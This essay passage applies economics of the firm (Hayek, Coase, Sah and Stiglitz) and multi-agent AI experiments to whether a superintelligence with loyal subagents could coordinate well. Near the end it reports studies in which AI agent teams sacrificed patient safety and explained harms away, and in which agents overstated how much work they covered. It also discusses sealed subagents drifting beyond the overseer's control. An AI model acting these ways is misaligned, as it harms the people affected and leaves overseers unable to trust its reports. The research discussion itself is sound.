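Shah's main reply to Dai was that companies have coordination problems that do not come from conflicting goals. In the large companies where he had worked, he did not feel at odds with the company's aims, but the company's plan, "to the extent that one existed", was too large and complex for him to understand easily. He suggested that working without fully understanding the plan might be most efficient even for perfectly aligned agents, since explaining the whole plan to everyone could take more effort than it was worth.

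Hanson had made a similar point in his reply to Shulman, writing that even perfectly matched values are consistent with quite poor coordination. Two subagents with one goal can each wait for the other to act, or choose designs that do not fit together. Dai took the remark seriously and remained uncertain, but he could not find a list by Hanson of the causes of poor coordination other than differing values, and Hanson did not reply when Dai asked him.

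Dai answered Shah with Hanson's own divisions model. If the workers and managers all shared one goal, each division could run like a separate company, with the centre stepping in only occasionally. Nobody would have to understand the whole plan. Suppose that coordinating two subagents would bring a gain of 15, but the overseer would use up 20 worth of time and computation understanding what they are doing. The overseer should then leave them alone, and they will do as well as two separate companies would. If better communication cuts the 20 to 5, the system gains 10. As with Williamson's control-loss model, difficult communication reduces the gain from being one organisation but does not by itself make one organisation worse than many. Shah came to think that conflicts of interest are a significantly larger problem than the others.

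In human firms the two problems make each other worse. McAfee and McMillan (1990), in *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale*, found that private information harms a hierarchy more the further the person who holds it is from the person who decides. They also concluded that hierarchies need rents to function, meaning payments above what people would otherwise require, so a firm with many layers may not survive in a competitive industry. If the informed people collect those rents because they could otherwise misuse what they know, loyal subagents would not demand them, but their messages would still take time to pass up through the layers.

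### Hayek's argument from local knowledge

The most famous argument of this kind comes from Friedrich Hayek's essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). As Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) recount in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. Hayek answered that no single mind ever has the necessary facts. Much of what matters is knowledge of a particular time and place, such as which lorry is about to make a half-empty journey, or what surplus stock a business could draw on if supplies failed. People often cannot put such knowledge into words, and it may be out of date before it reaches the planners.

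Hayek's argument does not depend on anyone lying or shirking, so a shared goal does not answer it. But the argument is against making every decision at the centre, which selective intervention does not do. A human owner who leaves a decision to the person on the spot risks that person using it for his own benefit. A subagent with the overseer's goal would decide as the overseer would with the same knowledge, so the overseer can let it act on what it knows and keep the power to overrule it.

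Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think powerful AI weakens Hayek's argument itself. They adapt Grossman and Hart's theory of ownership to firms such as a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. Each of them invests effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Either the managers own their cafés or the headquarters owns both.

Two numbers decide which is better. The first, λ, is the factor by which an extra bit of a manager's effort becomes more valuable when the headquarters can direct both cafés together. The second, α, is the share of that effort's ordinary value that the manager could still obtain without the headquarters, if she owned her café. Let v be the ordinary value, with the headquarters' help but only one café. The bargaining rule in the model gives a manager who owns her café an incentive of v/6 + αv/2, plus a term that is the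 same under either arrangement. If the headquarters owns both cafés, her incentive is λv/6 plus the same term. The second is larger when

λ > 1 + 3α.

The headquarters always has stronger incentives when it owns both, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better. If a manager could obtain a fifth of the value without the headquarters, coordination would have to raise the value of her extra effort by more than 60 per cent to meet the condition.

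This assumes that the headquarters can run a café without its manager. If her knowledge exists only in her head, owning the café gives the headquarters nothing to coordinate without her. The headquarters then has the same incentives whoever owns the café, while the manager has stronger incentives if she owns it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig regard this as a formal version of Hayek's argument. But if AI can turn her knowledge into data that the headquarters can copy, the condition above applies again.

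They then add a limit on attention. Suppose there are N similar cafés and the headquarters can keep track of only K of them. Central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

With 100 cafés and α at a fifth, λ must be above about 6.0 if headquarters can follow 20 of them, but only above about 1.2 if AI lets it follow all 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

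Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find some early signs of this in American retailing. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said that the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Nationally, the share of retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. The cookie shops are a clear case of a headquarters taking over decisions once it had the information to make them. The national figures are much weaker evidence, because chains can also grow through cheaper transport or stronger buying power. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also caution that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

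They also see reasons why an economy run entirely by AI might leave some decisions to local units. Messages travel no faster than light, so a rover on Mars has to act before an instruction from Earth could reach it. Contracts between machines would still have gaps, because machines also create new situations. Distributed AI agents may therefore need their own control rights when something unforeseen happens.

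A rover that shares the overseer's goal would need permission to act, but it would not need to own anything. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, ownership matters because each manager invests to increase her own share of the profit. A manager who valued the whole chain's profit would invest just as much in a café that headquarters owned as in her own. A unified superintelligence with loyal parts could therefore make decisions centrally when it had the knowledge and leave the rest to its parts, without weakening their incentives. It could still use internal prices to tell its subagents how scarce computing power or materials were, but it would not need prices to motivate them.

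## Can one AI keep independent rivals inside itself?

A subagent that shares the overseer's goal doesn't need profits to make it work hard. But markets also let people try several approaches to a problem and find out which works. An AI with perfectly loyal parts could lose this benefit if all the parts made the same mistakes, or if the overseer stopped the more unusual attempts before they produced a result.

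### Competition as a way of finding out

Hayek's 1945 essay was about knowledge that somebody already has. In a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), he turned to facts that nobody knows until people compete. Nobody would hold an examination or a poetry contest if they already knew who would win, and Hayek thought the same was true of business. If anyone knew which goods people wanted and the cheapest way to make them, as textbook models assume, competition would be a wasteful way to organise production. It is useful because nobody knows these things in advance, which is also why its results surprise people and upset many of their plans.

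This argument holds even if workers aren't lazy. Hayek complained that economists talk about incentives as if they were mainly a way to make people exert themselves. He said the most important function of prices is that they "tell us what we should accomplish, not how much". Subagents that worked hard without reward would still need a way to find out which work was worth doing.

Hayek also argued that only the managers' knowledge can affect how an organisation runs, while a market draws on what all its participants know. Selective intervention mostly avoids this problem, but whenever the overseer overrules a subagent, its knowledge replaces the subagent's. Hayek warned that discovery fails if a majority can stop the few who want to try something new, and an overseer with final authority can stop any subagent from doing so.

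He conceded that a market produces less than would be possible if someone could gather all the knowledge that people have or could acquire and enter it into a computer. This concession did little to weaken his case in 1968, because nobody could do that. A superintelligence might come much closer, though somebody would still have to acquire the knowledge first.

Hayek's theory is hard to test. To check whether competition has found everything worth finding, a researcher would already have to know those things, and then nobody would need the competition. Hayek relied on history, which he thought showed that societies with competition discover more than societies without it. But these societies also differed in many other ways, and we can't use their history to decide how many rivals a single AI should keep.

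### What another judge adds

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz made part of this idea more precise by studying how organisations combine the opinions of people who make mistakes. Each judge sometimes rejects a good project or accepts a bad one. In what they call a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if either of two judges approves it, as when an entrepreneur refused by one bank gets a loan from another. In a hierarchy, both levels have to approve it.

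Their shorter paper from the year before, *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), gives the formulas. If each judge independently approves a project with probability p, a polyarchy approves it with probability p + (1 − p)p, which equals p(2 − p). The (1 − p)p term covers projects that the first judge rejects and the second accepts. A hierarchy approves a project with probability p².

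Suppose each judge approves a good project with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3. A polyarchy approves 96 per cent of good projects and 51 per cent of bad ones, while a hierarchy approves 64 per cent of good projects and 9 per cent of bad ones.

Whether the polyarchy or the hierarchy does better depends on how much a good project earns compared with what a bad one loses. Suppose half of 100 proposals are good, and a good project earns $3 million while a bad one loses $1 million. A single judge would approve 40 good projects and 15 bad ones and make $105 million. The polyarchy would make $118.5 million and the hierarchy $91.5 million. If a good project earned only $1 million, the hierarchy would make the most, with $27.5 million, against $25 million for the single judge and $22.5 million for the polyarchy.

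The single judge comes exactly halfway between the other two in both cases. Ignoring the cost of the extra opinion, an organisation with two independent judges can therefore nearly always beat a single judge by choosing the right rule. Sah and Stiglitz considered that cost in a follow-up, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988). Committee members may save one another from their worst errors, but they use up time and delay decisions.

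If the judges are identical copies that see the same evidence and make the same errors, neither arrangement improves on a single judge. Both approve 80 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones.

Today's AI systems are somewhere in between. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model classified whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Together they were right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent.

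People also disagreed about some of these sentences, so the majority view is an imperfect standard, and choosing projects is a different task. But as an illustration, the next table uses Kohli's correlation in the worked example. Each cell gives the chance of approving a good project, followed by the chance of approving a bad one.

| Rule | Independent judges | Errors correlated at 0.39 | Identical copies |
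|---|---|---|---|
| Either can approve | 0.96 / 0.51 | 0.90 / 0.43 | 0.80 / 0.30 |
| Both must approve | 0.64 / 0.09 | 0.70 / 0.17 | 0.80 / 0.30 |

At that correlation, the polyarchy that made $118.5 million would make about $113 million. The extra judge would add about $8 million instead of $13.5 million.

### A slow test from outside

Good judges can choose among projects in advance, but someone still has to find out how the projects turn out. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* starts from Coase's observation that firms in a market are not themselves run as markets. Gwern argues that the market and the firm each make up for a weakness in the other. Planning inside a firm is fast but can be wrong in ways the planners do not notice, while bankruptcy is slow and wasteful but very hard to cheat.

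Bankruptcy gives one yes-or-no answer about an enormous number of decisions, so nobody could run a business on that signal alone. Planning gets far more out of the same experience. In a standard exercise where a program learns to balance a pole on a cart, one planning method can succeed in as few as 10 attempts, while cruder methods can struggle to do it in 10,000. But a planner with a false picture of the world will pursue a bad plan just as efficiently. A firm's internal measures, such as daily users, may look healthy until it runs out of money.

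One of Gwern's examples shows that a single developer can run both levels. In 2018 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a population of 30 agents to play a video game where teams capture each other's flags. Within each match, an agent learned quickly from the points it earned for flags and attacks. But an agent could earn many points and still lose, so a slower process compared match results and replaced the weaker agents with altered copies of the stronger ones. It also adjusted how much weight each agent gave to different kinds of points.

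The 30 agents were real rivals inside one project, and they were judged by whether they won matches, a test they could not rewrite. But the selection process replaced agents based only on their results, whereas a superintelligent overseer would also have forecasts of which agents were promising.

Gwern notes that selection does little to improve firms, because a successful firm can't make an exact copy of itself. Software can be copied exactly, so selection might work better among subagents than among firms. But copying the winner also reduces the variety that selection needs, which is why DeepMind's process altered the copies.

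Bankruptcy normally tests a firm as a whole. In his exchange with Dai about Hanson's divisions model, Rohin Shah wrote that once separate companies become divisions, they "live or die as a group", so the firm loses what it could have learned by seeing which companies succeed and which fail. He guessed that this loss was small. Dai replied that each division can keep its own profit-and-loss account, and the firm can close any division whose losses exceed its benefits to the rest. But he admitted that those benefits might be hard to judge.

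Suppose a division loses $10 million a year, but the head office believes the division's research saves other divisions $12 million. Closing the division would be a mistake if that estimate is right, but no customer has ever paid $12 million for the research. An independent laboratory would have to persuade the other businesses to pay for its research, and their payments would give some evidence of its value.

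Shah thought Dai's reply was a good point. He had imagined each division becoming the only one of its kind, so that the firm couldn't replace it even if it were inefficient, but he wasn't sure this would happen. An AI could prevent it by giving every important task to at least two subagents and comparing them, if it was willing to do some of the work twice.

It could also test its subagents' work against nature or mathematics. A new alloy either bears the load or breaks, and a proof checker rejects any proof with a faulty step. An overseer cannot change such results by adjusting a transfer price. These tests work without separate owners, so they answer much of Shah's objection in engineering, mathematics and laboratory science.

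Experiments are less useful for questions that take decades to settle, such as which branch of basic research will matter most. The overseer also decides which experiments to run and how long to wait for results. A firm that decides badly eventually loses business to its rivals. If one AI ran the whole economy, no rival could take over from it, and its mistakes might go uncorrected until something physically failed.

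### An overseer that thinks it knows better

The overseer keeps rival lines of work because it may be wrong about which will fail. If it stops every line it expects to fail, its own forecast decides which line wins. Yet stopping any one of those lines looks like a selective intervention that brings a net gain, because the computing power could go elsewhere.

In the polyarchy example, suppose the overseer is one of the two judges and cancels every project it would have rejected itself. This removes the projects that only the other judge approved, so the total falls from $118.5 million to the single judge's $105 million. The other judge then adds nothing, even if its errors are completely independent.

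An overseer that stood above both judges and made its own independent errors would do slightly better. With its veto, the system would approve about 77 per cent of good projects and 15 per cent of bad ones and make $107.6 million, which is still about $11 million less than if the overseer had stayed out. The veto could be an improvement if good projects were worth less, so the overseer's mistake is to use it without considering what the rival's approval is worth.

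This overseer stops work too soon, whereas the owners in Crémer's model and in Dewatripont and Maskin's forgave failures and rescued projects they should have dropped. The overseer can make this mistake even if its subagents aren't selfish and no one breaks a promise about pay.

### Tying the overseer's hands

The oldest remedy is for the overseer to bind itself in advance, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast. Williamson's version in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* is to refuse mergers with little expected benefit. This keeps an owner from acquiring the power to meddle, but it does not restrain one who has already merged. The equivalent for an AI would be to leave its rivals outside as separate systems, which abandons the goal of keeping them inside.

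Odysseus himself stayed on the ship, so his case is closer to what an overseer would need. He stayed tied up because his crew had wax in their ears and could not hear him beg for release. In a unified superintelligence, every part would receive the order to release it and obey. To bind itself, the overseer would need some part that does not accept its later commands, such as a computer that runs one research programme for a year and ignores all messages until it finishes.

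A sealed budget of this kind would prevent rescues as well as early cuts, because the research programme could not receive extra resources. It would also prevent the overseer from stopping work that really had become pointless. Sealing the budget for a shorter period would limit this waste but protect fewer of the slow projects that most need protection.

### Property rights written in code

Software could also give each subagent a budget that can't be transferred without the subagent's consent. *Alignment as Institutional Design*, an April 2026 proposal by Rui Chai, develops a version of this idea. Chai uses Coase's reasoning to decide how many modules, or groups of parameters that work together, should compete within one AI system. The system learns little from competition if it has too few modules, but having too many requires too much computation, which is also the problem that rules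 out a contest between single parameters.

Chai's design has five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation. Each module earns computing resources by its performance, and the others cannot use up its share. Chai compares these boundaries to property rights because they show which module used which resources and what it achieved with them. One suggested rule is that no module's share may fall below 5 per cent.

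Such a floor would keep an unpopular line of work alive, but it also limits the number of modules. With five modules, the floors would reserve a quarter of the system's resources. With twenty, they would reserve all of them, leaving nothing to compete for. An AI with fifty modules would have to guarantee each one less than 2 per cent, which might not be enough to complete anything.

Chai's modules are also not rivals in Sah and Stiglitz's sense, because they do different jobs. Competition between a reasoning module and a knowledge module might show which needs more computing power for a given task. To get two independent opinions on the same question, the system would need two reasoning modules that make different mistakes.

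The proposal leaves these rights open to revision. People would keep the power to redraw the modules, set the starting strength of the links between them, and watch for trouble, such as one module taking more resources without producing more. Chai thinks this supervision must be permanent because competition can settle into a stable but useless pattern in which every module saves effort by producing bland answers. *Alignment as Institutional Design* reports no experiments of its own, so readers can't tell from it how often that would happen. If a superintelligence held these powers instead, its modules would have property rights only as long as it chose to respect them.

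### Different minds and closed envelopes

A protected rival is of little use if it thinks exactly like the overseer, so the overseer could deliberately train its subagents on different data or with different methods. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that adding more language models does little by itself. On the kinds of language task that Kohli used, 32 models were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

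Choosing the models more carefully did help. Li and colleagues began with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. This raised a measure of the panels' diversity by 25 to 56 per cent and their accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models removed ranked between first and sixth when judged alone, and those added ranked between fifteenth and thirty-second. An overseer that ranked its subagents by individual results and cut the worst might remove the ones that added most to the group. The gains in accuracy were small, though, and greater diversity does not always produce better answers.

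Variety can also be hard to achieve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI system, built to make decisions, at grading work against written criteria. Their errors were correlated, and the language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors of one decision model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even closer agreement in forecasting, which is more like an overseer's task of predicting which project will fail. Across 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, though some models may have seen some of the answers in training, which could distort those figures. Shared training data may explain much of the similarity. If so, a superintelligence that could gather its own data might achieve more variety, but it would have to stop its subagents from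 sharing everything they learned.

Restricting information could protect both sides. If the overseer received no progress reports, only the result of an outside test on an agreed date, it would have little basis for a confident early cut. It would be like Crémer's distant customer, who knows too little to be lenient. However, it would also miss chances to coordinate the work, which are the reason for having one system.

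Hiding the overseer's opinion from the subagents requires a smaller sacrifice. If a subagent sees the overseer's forecast before making its own, it may adopt it, leaving one independent judgment instead of two. Both could instead record their forecasts before either sees the other's. The overseer would still learn what the subagent thought and could overrule it.

### Autonomy that the overseer can take back

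Sealed budgets, property rights and hidden reports all face the same dilemma. If the overseer can take back a rival's autonomy, it will be most tempted to do so when it feels sure the rival is wrong, which is when an independent attempt can add the most. If it can't, part of the system is outside its authority, which makes the system less like one AI and more like a group of separate AIs.

Gwern gives an example of how a check can fail when people can switch it off. Some people with leprosy or diabetes cannot feel pain and injure themselves without noticing. Researchers made them gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and warned of danger. The patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient. When the researchers added electric shocks, patients switched the device off before doing something dangerous, then switched it back on. Ordinary pain works better because people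 cannot dismiss it at will, but for the same reason chronic pain can torment someone for years without protecting them.

The dilemma is real, but the overseer can choose how much authority to give up. It could seal ten research budgets for a year, totalling 5 per cent of its computing power, and keep full authority over the rest. By a strict definition it would no longer be unified, but it would have lost very little control. It could also seal only the work that can do least harm, because a sealed subagent might come to pursue its own reward instead of the shared goal, and the overseer could not intervene if it did. Subagents searching for proofs on an isolated computer are less dangerous than subagents running a chemical plant.

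The overseer loses less by sealing a budget if the subagent is loyal. If new evidence showed that the project was hopeless, a loyal subagent would want to stop too, so the overseer could persuade it to stop without having the power to order it. But the subagent has to weigh the evidence for itself, because if it gives way whenever the overseer disagrees, it is no more independent than a copy.

Loyalty also makes revocable autonomy more useful, because a loyal subagent keeps working even if it expects the overseer to cut its project. The power to revoke then does harm only when the overseer stops a project it should have continued, and how often that happens depends on how well the overseer judges its own forecasts.

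### Knowing how often it is wrong

Hayek's remark about contests suggests a reply to the whole problem. The overseer needs rivals only if it doesn't know which line of work will succeed, and in that case it should realise this and give them time. An overseer that values exploration correctly therefore has no reason to cut any of them too early.

The reply holds in the worked example. As one of the two judges, the overseer rejects 10 of the 50 good projects and 35 of the 50 bad ones. Going ahead with all 45 would lose $5 million, so the overseer would cancel them if it relied only on its own judgment. On average, the other judge approves 8 of those good projects and 10.5 of the bad ones, and going ahead with just these would make $13.5 million. An overseer that treats its rival's approval as evidence will let them continue, even if it is free to cancel them.

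To do this, however, it has to know its own error rate. Suppose it believes it misses one good project in 20 but actually misses one in five. It would then expect only 2 good projects among those the other judge approved, along with the 10.5 bad ones, for a total loss of $4.5 million. It would cancel them all and give up the $13.5 million.

An AI might become overconfident by consulting its own copies. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. If nine independent judges of similar ability had agreed, they would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. An overseer that mistook the models' agreement for independent confirmation would expect one error in 10,000 cases, when the actual rate was about one in 11.

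Experience would not necessarily correct it. The overseer sees how its approved projects turn out, so it can learn how often it approves bad ones. But a cancelled project produces no result, so the overseer never finds out how many good ones it cancelled. This is a small version of Hayek's difficulty in testing the value of competition.

The overseer could get the missing evidence by sparing, at random, one in ten of the projects it would otherwise cancel. In the example this would cost about $0.5 million for every 100 proposals. Over time the overseer would see about 22 per cent of the spared projects succeed, where it had expected about 7 per cent. It would have to respect the lottery even when it felt certain that a project was hopeless, but that is a much smaller commitment than giving up authority over its rivals. The method works best when projects are cheap and quick. For a line of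 research that needs thirty years, the overseer would have to keep paying for work it expected to fail, with no results for most of that time to show whether it was right.

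## Experiments with AI agents organised as markets, hierarchies and single workers

Researchers were building markets inside AI systems in the 1990s, long before language models could take part in them. One influential design was the Hayek machine. Eric Baum, a computer scientist at the NEC Research Institute, described an early version in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* and a later one in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999).

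### The Hayek machine

The machine is a population of small programs, or agents, that buy and sell control of a puzzle. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, tested it mainly on Blocks World, a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. The first stack is a pattern, and the machine has to copy it onto the second stack by moving one block at a time among the other three. It receives a reward only when it declares the copy finished and the copy is right. Control changes hands as follows:

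1. Each agent works out what it would do with the blocks as they stand and bids for the right to do it. It cannot bid more than it owns.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner and makes its moves.
3. It then collects the next winner's bid, plus any reward from the puzzle.
4. Agents that become rich enough create altered copies of themselves. Agents whose wealth falls below their starting capital disappear.

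Suppose solving a block-stacking puzzle earns a reward of 8. One agent buys control for 2 and removes some wrong blocks. A second pays the first 5 for control and stacks the right blocks. A third pays the second 7.5, declares the puzzle finished and collects the 8. Their profits are 3, 2.5 and 0.5, so the first two agents earn something for their work even though only the third receives the reward.

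Baum and Durdanovic enforced property rights and conserved money. At any time, one agent owned the whole puzzle, and only that agent could act on it, sell it or receive its reward. An owner could refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which cost it nothing because it paid the bid to itself. Any money one agent paid went to another. Under these rules, if agents make only profitable trades, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing what the whole group gets from the puzzle.

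John Holland's earlier "classifier systems" had no such rules. Several programs could be active at once and share the reward, so a program could be rewarded for being active at the right moment even if it had made things worse. Williamson's two divisions had a similar dispute over who deserved the savings from a new process.

Baum and Durdanovic broke the rules to test whether they mattered. When agents could get money from somewhere other than the puzzle, they learned to get it there and left the hard puzzles unsolved. When a tax on computing time drained money too quickly, the remaining agents behaved almost at random. In another test, a lottery weighted by the bids chose each auction's winner, so an owner could lose the puzzle even with the highest bid. Under that rule, the agents never solved a puzzle with a pattern of more than six blocks.

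With the rules intact, the Hayek machine's best run solved almost 90 per cent of puzzles with 200-block patterns, while rival learning methods managed at most eight blocks. The Hayek machine and its rivals all had a built-in function that counted how many blocks were already correct. Without it, the Hayek machine reached about 50 blocks. It also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube before it stopped improving, and it solved 15 puzzles from the commercial game Rush Hour.

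The lottery test is the closest of these to an owner who interferes, but it took control away at random, not where doing so would help. The agents also could not foresee the lottery and work less in response, as one of Williamson's managers might. The lottery did its damage through selection, presumably because profits no longer showed which agents were useful.

### Why these markets stayed small

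*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) traces how the idea developed. In 2001 Ivo Kwee, Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber added an external memory so that the market could handle problems where agents see only part of the situation. In 2020 Michael Chang and colleagues changed the auction so that the winner pays the second-highest bid, which removes the usual reason to bid less than one's true value. They proved that an equilibrium of this market gives the best possible behaviour for the whole system. The proof concerns a fixed auction, so it does not cover an auctioneer who changes the rules after seeing the bids.

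Neural networks meanwhile became the standard approach. Their training method calculates which way to adjust each part, whereas a market has to try large numbers of programs more or less blindly and keep many of them in memory.

The earlier machines also differ from a real economy because one agent owns everything until it sells. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a "wide" market, in which agents own separate goods and work at the same time. This would allow more specialisation, but finding prices for many goods at once can take an impractical amount of computation. It is also unclear how to divide property among agents that see only part of the world. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest using language models as the agents, but report no experiments.

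### Asking models to bid for work

In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) tested whether language models can predict their own performance well enough to take part in a market. They gave six models 93 software tasks, each a real bug in a public program with tests to check the fix. Before attempting a task, each model estimated its chance of success and how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) it would use.

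Fradkin and Krishnan then turned the estimates into bids. Let p be the model's stated chance of success and c its expected cost in dollars. A model that fails pays a $2 penalty, so to break even it has to bid

b = [c + 2(1 − p)]/p.

The model had no rival bidders and won the job if its bid was no higher than the buyer's maximum price, a random amount between zero and $1.

| Model | Stated chance of success | Actual success | Expected tokens | Actual tokens | Auctions won | Profit per task | Profit with perfect foresight |
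|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |
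| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 solved the same share of tasks, but Gemini won almost 16 times as many auctions. Under the formula, a model that puts its chance of success below two-thirds has to bid more than $1 even if tokens are free, and no buyer in the simulation would pay that much. GPT-5.2 usually put its chance near or below two-thirds, so it bid too high to win work it could have done.

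A model can accurately predict its average success rate without accurately predicting which tasks it will fail. Only the two Claude models predicted success on individual tasks more accurately than a forecast that gave every task the model's overall success rate. When Fradkin and Krishnan showed each model a summary of its record on other tasks, the forecasts improved, but average profit hardly changed ($0.085 per task before and $0.082 after).

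This weakens one argument for an internal market. A price system is useful if bidders have information that the buyer lacks. Strange Loop Canon's *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, Krishnan's account of the project for general readers, suggests that a model's private information might be how well its own network suits a task. But a model cannot use that information in a bid if it cannot access it. An overseer that keeps good records might predict a subagent's success better than the subagent does.

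### A market against a manager

Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a live market on 50 of the tasks. All six models bid, the operator picked the bid with the best score, and if the winner failed, a different model got a second try. The market solved 29 tasks. GPT-5.2, working alone with the same tools and also two tries, solved 24. If the two arrangements were equally good, a gap of this size would arise by chance about three times in ten.

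They then replaced the bidding with a manager, another language model that read the tasks and assigned the workers directly. The manager's team solved 27 tasks. A rerun of the market solved 23, and a version in which the models first saw a summary of their own record solved 28. Two runs of the same market differed by six tasks, so these results don't show whether bidding is better or worse than a manager. Fradkin and Krishnan think the first market's advantage came mainly from having several different models.

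Better tools made a larger difference. Working alone, GPT-5.2 solved 37 of the same tasks when it could run tests and revise its work, which the live market did not allow.

Rohit Krishnan then compared three arrangements on 15 tasks he had written himself, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis. In the first, one strong model did everything. In the second, a managing model split each task among three workers, collected their answers, looked for weaknesses and revised the result. In the third, three models bid for each task, a judge checked the winner's answer, and another model could try if the winner did badly. Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek* reports the results.

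| Arrangement | Average score out of 10 | Total cost | Score on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 7.2 | $1.34 | 7.1 |
| One model alone | 7.2 | $1.69 | 5.1 |
| Manager with workers | 6.7 | $5.33 | 5.2 |

Krishnan attributes the market's success on reasoning tasks to second tries. A probability problem may have one right answer but several ways to reach it, so when one model fails, another can start afresh. This is much like Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, and errors the models share would limit the gain here too.

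Coding tasks mostly needed one consistent design, which a single model could keep track of from start to finish. The manager did best on a code cleanup task that divided naturally into parts. The market did best on only one of the five coding tasks. It sent most of the work to GPT-5.2, and in 4 of 15 coding runs no model took the job.

Fifteen tasks are too few to support much of these conclusions. The market led the single model by an average of 2 points over five reasoning tasks, or 10 points in total. Krishnan says most of that lead came from one problem, whose answer was 10/33, and that only the market ever solved it. On a ten-point scale, that problem alone could account for the whole lead. The market's overall lead over the manager was 7.5 points, which is less than one task can be worth.

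The manager cost four times as much as the market, and this difference is harder to dismiss. But it shows only that this manager's routine of splitting, criticising and revising was expensive, and another manager's might not be. An overseer could also ask a different model for a second try without holding an auction.

No one seems to have published a rerun of Krishnan's comparison with the stronger models released since, although other experiments were using Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 by October 2026. Newer models may have better self-knowledge, which would help a market, or be better at dividing up work, which would help a manager.

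### Copies that leave safety to someone else

Splitting work can cause trouble even when the workers are all copies of the same model and have no rival goals. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one AI agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

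The instructions required a program that caught at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The two goals were incompatible. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to $1,445. Srinivasan and colleagues wanted to see which goal the agents would give up under each arrangement.

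Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 but no more than about 5 for two weaker models. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation.

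Srinivasan and colleagues mainly blame diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Programmers in a team were less likely than single agents to test the assembled program on real data. When they noticed that it would harm patients, they were more likely to explain the problem away or treat it as somebody else's job. Across all the models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. Among runs with the same record of testing, finding harm and trying to fix it, the gap was only 4 points.

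That comparison does not prove that the lack of testing caused the gap, because runs with more testing may have differed in other ways. Another language model also judged each agent's actions from its transcript. The lack of testing explained the gap much less well on the news task.

Asking the agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements, and one programmer became responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any file.

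*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) points to a related problem with delegating work. It compared 600 runs in which a model had to use subagents with 600 in which it could not. Models with subagents covered more of the material they had to review, but when a review was incomplete, the report could still mislead readers about how much the model and its subagents had covered.

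These results support Rohin Shah's reply to Wei Dai that a shared goal does not remove every coordination problem. The programmers had no profits to protect and no boss to deceive, but they kept to their assigned parts, as a developer usually wants, and none of them took responsibility for the whole program. This failure comes from dividing the work rather than from common ownership. Two separate companies that each wrote half the program could fail in the same way, so the result does not explain why one owner would do worse than two.

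### Shared budgets without owners

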